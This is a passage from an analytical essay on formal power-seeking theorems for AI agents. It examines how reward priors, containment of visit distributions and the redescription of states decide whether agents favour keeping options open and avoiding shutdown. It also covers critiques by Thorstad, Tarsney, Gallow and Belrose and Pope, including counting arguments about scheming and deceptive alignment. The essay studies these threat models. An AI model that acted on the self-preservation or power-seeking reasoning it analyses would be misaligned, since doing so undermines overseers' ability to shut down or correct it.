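For example, someone might assume that goals depend on the colours of rooms but not on their serial numbers, and draw independent uniform weights for the colours. Adding more serial numbers then doesn't change the scores of L and R. A critic can still argue that goals might depend on serial numbers, but the disagreement is now about an explicit assumption.

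Halpern and Koller give an exact condition for this limited kind of invariance. If a method starts from a prior and updates it in the standard way, its conclusions are invariant under a faithful redescription, whatever the evidence, exactly when the initial priors in the two languages correspond.

When there are finitely many possibilities, the condition also shows which redescriptions are safe under a uniform prior. Splitting every possibility into the same number of versions is safe. If one goal is chosen uniformly from the five terminal states, doubling all of them leaves L's POWER at 6/10 and R's at 4/10, but doubling only the b-states makes R's POWER higher than L's.

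Fitelson recommends a similar approach to inductive logic. How strongly premises support a conclusion would depend explicitly on a probability model. Fitelson compares this to velocity in special relativity, which depends on a frame of reference but is objective once we have specified one. In the same way, we can calculate the POWER of L once we have specified the environment, the discount rate and the reward prior. Turner and colleagues already write the reward prior as a subscript on POWER.

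### Using a set of priors

Someone who can't decide on one prior can use several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of the principle of indifference prefer to represent complete ignorance by a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1.

Whether a set of priors ranks L and R by POWER depends on how broad the set is. A set containing both the independent-state prior and the colour prior does not rank them, because L's POWER is 3/4 under the first and 1/2 under the second, while R's is 2/3 under both. A narrower set can rank them. If someone mixes the two priors, giving the colour prior probability p, L's POWER is 3/4 − p/4, which is above 2/3 when p is below 1/3. Anyone who is sure that p is at most 1/4 can therefore conclude that L has more POWER without choosing an exact value for p.

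Halpern and Koller show how the set of priors must grow as we permit more redescriptions. To be safe under all faithful redescriptions, it has to contain every prior that excludes no possibility, and it then supports only the trivial conclusions described above. They also construct a compromise. Suppose goals have two components, such as preferences about colour and size. The set of all priors that make the components independent stays the same if we describe colours or sizes more finely, as long as we don't mix the components. This set keeps the assumption that colour and size preferences are unrelated, without specifying which colours an agent is likely to prefer.

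A broad set of priors can become informative once there is data. Halpern and Koller cite 1996 work by the statistician Peter Walley, who represented ignorance by a set of Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of priors over proportions. Suppose each agent in a population wants to reach exactly one terminal state. In a simple version of Walley's approach, each prior has the weight of one imagined observation, divided in some way among the possible goals. Before we observe any agents, the probability that an agent's goal is among the a-states can be anything between 0 and 1.

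Now suppose 100 agents choose freely among all five terminal states, and 40 choose an a-state. The POWER of L is then between 40/101 and 41/101, or about 0.40, and the POWER of R is between 60/101 and 61/101, or about 0.60. Splitting the b-states into more versions doesn't change these ranges, because they depend only on how many agents chose each side. But to apply the result elsewhere, we would still have to decide which of the new options correspond to the a-states.

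## Comparisons that hold under every prior, and the argument that AI will seek power

Some comparisons between states hold under every reward prior. If an agent at s can reproduce everything that an agent at s′ can do in the long run, s has at least as much long-run POWER as s′ whatever the prior. The ranking of L and R, however, depends on the prior. Arguments that AI will seek power usually rely on comparisons of this kind, so they have to assume something about how goals are distributed.

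### Containment

Consider an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, which is the limit γ = 1. All that matters is the share of time it eventually spends in each state. Call a vector of these shares a long-run visit distribution, and let D(s) be the set of those that policies can produce from s. The entries of each vector d sum to 1. In this limit the subtraction of R(s) no longer makes a difference, so

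POWER(s, 1) = E[max of d·r over all d in D(s)]

Let C(s) be the convex hull of D(s), the set of all weighted averages of members of D(s). A weighted average never exceeds the largest of the numbers averaged, so d·r has the same maximum over C(s) as over D(s).

Suppose C(s′) lies inside C(s). For any reward function r, the maximum over the larger set is at least the maximum over the smaller one. This also holds on average under every prior, so s has at least as much POWER as s′.

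The converse also holds. If C(s′) does not lie inside C(s), then some d′ in D(s′) lies outside C(s). An MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so C(s) is a closed, bounded, convex region. The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees a flat boundary with d′ strictly on one side and all of C(s) on the other. In other words, there is a vector r such that

d′·r > d·r for every d in C(s)

We can treat r as a reward function. Adding a constant to all rewards changes both sides of the inequality equally, and multiplying them by a positive number preserves it, so we can rescale r to lie between 0 and 1. A prior that puts all its weight on the rescaled r then gives s′ more POWER than s.

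A comparison therefore holds under every prior exactly when containment holds. Requiring that the prior not rule out any goal would not add any comparisons, because s′ still has more POWER if we mix the prior on r with a small enough share of the independent uniform prior.

For γ below 1, the same proof works with discounted averages over the states visited after s, but containment is harder to achieve because the route matters too. State W, whose only exit leads to L, gives access to the same three terminal states as L, so at γ = 1 the two have equal POWER under every prior. When γ is below 1, neither contains the other, because an agent at W must visit L next. If only L has a reward of 1, W scores 1−γ and L scores 0. If only a1 has a reward of 1, W scores γ and L scores 1.

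### An agent that can switch itself off

An agent that is off stays off, so its only long-run visit distribution puts all its time in the off state. A running agent that can switch itself off has this option too, and possibly others, so by containment it has at least as much POWER as the agent that is already off, whatever the prior. Even if the off state always has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, both agents have a POWER of 1.

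The running agent must be able to reach the off state with certainty. If its best chance of getting there is 90%, the same reward function gives it a POWER of only 0.9. When γ is below 1, the agent still scores 1 if it can switch off in one step, but only γ if it needs two.

L and R are not comparable in this way, because C(L) and C(R) have no point in common. C(L) is a triangle with corners at a1, a2 and a3, and C(R) is a line segment from b1 to b2. However, a starting state that leads to both L and R has at least as much long-run POWER as either.

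An optimal agent may shut down even if it has more POWER while running, because an agent whose goal is to be off has no use for the extra options. Suppose a running agent can settle in the off state or in either of two others. Under independent uniform rewards, switching off is best for a third of all goals. Another prior could make switching off best for 99% of goals, or for none, and the running agent would still have at least as much POWER as the one that is off.

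Turner and colleagues separately show that if an agent could settle in shutdown or in some other state, then for most priors, in the orbit sense, ending up somewhere other than shutdown is at least as likely to be optimal. The same is true of any single state in which an agent could stay. For example, a robot in a room tends not to idle forever at the exact centre, although it may pass through. Shutdown differs only in that the robot can't leave it. The result depends on modelling shutdown as one state among several.

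### Merging and splitting states

If no goal distinguishes between certain states, we can merge them by adding up the time spent in each. Merging is a linear operation on visit distributions, so it preserves containment. A comparison that holds under every prior on a detailed list of states therefore also holds after merging.

Merging can also create new comparisons. If b1 in the colour example is red instead of blue, an agent at L can end up only with red, while an agent at R can end up with red or green. So R has at least as much POWER as L under every prior over colour weights, although the two are still not comparable over states.

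Splitting states can make a comparison fail. Suppose the off state records when the agent switched off. An agent that switched off at step 1 is in the state "off since step 1", but an agent still running at that point can only reach "off since step 2" or later. If only "off since step 1" has a reward, the switched-off agent has a POWER of 1 and the running agent has a POWER of 0.

The shutdown comparison assumes that no goal under consideration depends on when or how the agent stopped, but some realistic goals depend on the time of shutdown. If an operator tells an agent to stop now, and the agent's goal is to obey, switching itself off an hour later is not equivalent to doing so immediately.

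If each state includes a complete log of past actions, nearly all comparisons that hold under every prior disappear. In a deterministic world, an agent has at least as much long-run POWER at a state as at any state it can reach from there. But two agents whose logs have diverged can never reach the same state, so neither has all the other's options.

### Agents with randomly generated goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses the same containment relation in a more general setting. An agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes, and a position offers more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. The agent maximises expected utility, but the model has no per-step rewards or discount rate.

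Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution with three properties:

- Symmetry: permuting the utilities among the outcomes does not change their probability.
- Regularity: every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- Non-uniformity: the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

The utilities don't have to be independent. Tarsney proves four results about an agent choosing between two positions, and the proofs rely on different properties:

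| What the stronger position offers | How the agent chooses | Property the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| All the weaker position's lotteries and more | More likely to choose the stronger | Regularity |
| All the weaker position's lotteries, in its interior | Almost certain to choose the stronger | Non-uniformity |
| A permuted copy of the weaker position's lotteries | At least as likely to choose the stronger | Symmetry |
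| A permuted copy, in its interior | More likely to choose the stronger | Symmetry and regularity |

A lottery is in the interior if the agent could shift a little probability between any two outcomes and the resulting lottery would still be available. The agent can then improve on the original lottery unless all outcomes are equally good.

Unlike the first two results, the last two depend on treating outcomes alike, as does any argument that favours L over R. If the outcomes are the five terminal states, L is more likely than R under every symmetric and regular distribution. The colour prior is not symmetric over those states, and it makes R more likely. Tarsney defends symmetry as a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. Used this way, symmetry is a form of the principle of indifference and, like that principle, depends on the list of outcomes.

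Tarsney applies the first two results to survival. If an agent is destroyed, the only lottery left is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing. This assumes that the outcomes don't record whether the agent is still running. If "off" is itself an outcome, a certainty of being off is at a corner of the space of lotteries, and a corner is never in the interior, so survival can't be almost certain to be preferred on this ground. Whether survival is nearly always better or just never worse therefore depends on what counts as an outcome.

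An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.5 to it, a stronger position is worth 0.6, and a failed attempt to reach the stronger one would leave it with 0. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 1/6.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of all such agents. In a version with five outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other four equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/7, with 1/7 for each of the rest. Two agents would evaluate these positions differently:

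| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: utility 0 for one outcome, 1 for the rest | 1 | 6/7 |
| Hard to please: utility 1 for one outcome, 0 for the rest | 1/4 | 3/7 |

Choosing the special outcome at random gives a symmetric distribution in both cases, and regular distributions can come as close to either as we like. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't determine which position random agents tend to prefer.

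Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, ranks highest under every prior because it includes all the lotteries available from any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict a lot about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, but relatively little about agents in a world where even the most powerful can't hope for it.

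Power in this sense need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all defer to any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly competitive, but the theorems don't describe when this happens.

### Thorstad's five challenges

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers whether such theorems support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom's thesis is that many agents would pursue power because it would help with many goals. Thorstad argues that the fear requires the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power or similar goals far enough to cause a permanent catastrophe. Money is useful for most people's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because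 they care about other things too.

Thorstad raises five challenges to the theorems, and only some of them concern the reward prior.

| Challenge | Objection | Does it concern the prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Premise shifting | The theorems are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as disempowering humanity | No |
| The wise fool problem | The agents are supposedly clever enough to defeat humanity, but the models of their thinking are very simple | No, it concerns the model of the agent |
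| Designer neutrality | The theorems assume almost nothing about the choices designers make | Yes |
| Threat durability | A simple technical change might remove the threat | Partly |
| Amorality | The agents lack moral understanding or motivation | Yes, because it concerns which goals are likely |

Designer neutrality also affects a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent takes resources from regions of the universe that matter little to it and uses them elsewhere. The danger to humans depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where they live. The model takes this weight as given, but Thorstad points out that designers would have strong reasons to make it large.

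An agent acts on the goal it has, so what it would do with a permuted goal doesn't affect its behaviour. Permuted goals matter only if designers could easily have produced an agent with one of them. Defenders can reply that designers don't install goals directly, and that many goals fit the same training. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about training-compatible goals takes this approach, but it still weights all the compatible goals equally.

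In a later version of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad reduces the list to three challenges and restates the objection to permutations as "the motivational inertness of involution", where an involution is a swap of the kind used in the permutation proof. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is best in 6 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes. With 99 crimes instead of three, helping would be best in 1% of the assignments, but adding crimes to the list does not make this person more likely to commit one.

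The example is convincing for a person whose character we know. We are uncertain about an unfamiliar AI system's goals, and a defender can say that the permutations represent this uncertainty, but they do so only if we have no evidence that favours some goals over others. Tarsney does not claim that real agents will have randomly generated goals, and leaves open whether they will be well enough aligned for their power to be benign. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about", so the argument for caution doesn't require an overwhelming majority of goals to lead to power-seeking.

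Thorstad's evidence about moral understanding is also evidence about the prior. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* includes a test of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Thorstad asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it understood the objection, but weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent. Thorstad's earlier paper also treats motivation as separate from understanding.

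### Replacing shutdown with Dreamland

Thorstad's example for threat durability replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. An agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. In each state, the agent might count a different number of sheep.

Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in any of three other states. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, shutting down is best for 1/4 of goals. If we replace shutdown with a Dreamland of 97 states, entering Dreamland is best for 97/100 of goals.

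Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see all its states as roughly equivalent, then counting states is not a reliable guide to what agents want, and the original argument about shutdown relied on counting states.

The second answer is more plausible. If every goal gives all the Dreamland states the same reward, entering Dreamland is best for 1/4 of goals, as with a single shutdown state. But a defender of this correction must also explain why the three states outside Dreamland should get separate rewards. If each goal rewarded those three states equally too, there would be one option on each side, and shutdown would be best for half of all goals. The argument that agents avoid shutdown therefore needs evidence about which differences between states affect reward.

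### Objections that no prior would answer

Premise shifting would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on a prior. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER disempower others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about the strength of the desire for power. A country may seek power without trying to destroy every rival, because it may also care somewhat about the people living in rival countries.

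Tarsney's results, and Turner's extension of the permutation theorems to lotteries, partly answer the wise fool problem. They apply to any agent that maximises expected utility, however sophisticated its reasoning, and don't assume reinforcement learning. But future AI systems may not maximise expected utility, and Tarsney is sceptical of the standard argument that they must.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the different problem that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, for example by making its achievement more probable. POWER is defined so that better positions have higher optimal values, which avoids this problem but may not match what Bostrom's thesis requires.

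### Gallow's random desires

Random goals need not lead to a general desire for power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality still makes some choices more likely than others. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. According to Thorstad's account, it also tends to keep its options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce the agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

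A bias against chance can arise because a lottery's expected utility is an average, which makes it less likely to be extreme than the utility of a certain outcome. For example, an agent might choose between a certain outcome and two lotteries, each of which gives one of two other outcomes with equal probability. If the five utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the certain outcome is best with probability 23/60, or about 38%, and each lottery is best with probability about 31%. The best of three options tends to have an unusually high value, which a lottery is less likely to reach.

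A different prior reverses this bias. Suppose exactly one of the five outcomes, chosen at random, has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. The certain outcome is then best with probability 1/5, and each lottery with probability 2/5. Both priors are symmetric across the outcomes, so symmetry alone does not determine whether the certain outcome or a lottery is more likely to be best.

In an online comment on a draft, Gallow described the paper's assumptions about rationality as standard and its probability distribution over desires as the natural target for criticism. Gallow had chosen the most natural distribution, and asked critics which one they would use instead to show that power-seeking is likely. Critics should have to answer this, since anyone who says that most goals favour power is relying on some distribution.

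### Counting goals and counting networks

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a similar argument about scheming, in which a neural network behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith had suggested that, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer, because many different goals could lead a model to scheme, while a model that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.

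Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument about overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them give wrong answers on other problems. If every such function were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

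Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training rarely produces such networks, so it must favour some functions over others.

Several people replied that the parallel argument is wrong to count functions, because training selects a network's numerical weights, and many more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. Suppose one simple function corresponds to 900 settings and 100 complicated functions correspond to one each. More than 99% of the functions are complicated, but 90% of the settings produce the simple one. On this view, the addition experiment refutes a uniform distribution over functions, but a count weighted by the number of settings could still show that most networks end up with unwanted goals.

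Another participant in the discussion asked what counting adds once the weights are based on simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value of its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

Defenders answered that "pursue some randomly chosen goal" can have a short description, with random bits filling in the details. In the same way, every simplicity prior contains an independent-state prior. How much weight that prior deserves in real training is an empirical question. Deception may also require more computation than honesty, which could make it less likely in networks with limited computing power.

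In CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, but placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of training levels was enough to fix the problem. Many strange goals were still compatible with this training, so the result is some evidence that compatible goals are not all equally likely. It doesn't show that more capable systems will be as easy to correct, especially if they can recognise when they are being trained.

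Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to assign probabilities to. The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle of indifference to variables that explain others. Goals might qualify if a network had a separate "goal slot" that directed the rest of its processing. Belrose and Pope argue instead that goals are a way of summarising behaviour, and that training usually produces many habits that apply in different situations. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting a uniform prior removes a reason to expect scheming but doesn't show that it is rare, so this estimate needs separate support. They offer some, including evidence that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do.

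*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, gives the general form of these arguments: there are many more Xs than Ys, so "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", we are much more likely to get an X. The disagreement is mostly about whether such a reason exists. The same criticism applies to the permutation theorems when someone reads a majority of permuted goals as a probability, but not to the containment result, which doesn't count goals.

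### Turner's later assessments

Turner has also become critical of how people use these results. In the notes of May 2023, where he calls the early posts practically irrelevant to alignment, he also points out that real policies are not optimal. He recommends the later work with Tadepalli, which drops the assumption of optimality and treats reward more realistically.

In early 2024, a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay prompted Turner to write a memo arguing that the field of AI alignment rests partly on confused ideas, prominently including counting arguments. Turner also stopped endorsing the 2021 post that had introduced the permutation results and the bound for simplicity priors. Turner still thought the post's technical explanations were right, but no longer agreed with its speculation. The post had suggested that similar symmetry arguments might explain why deceptive alignment, in which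 an AI system only pretends to share its designers' goals, is prevalent. In a 2024 note, Turner replied that nobody knows that deceptive alignment is prevalent.
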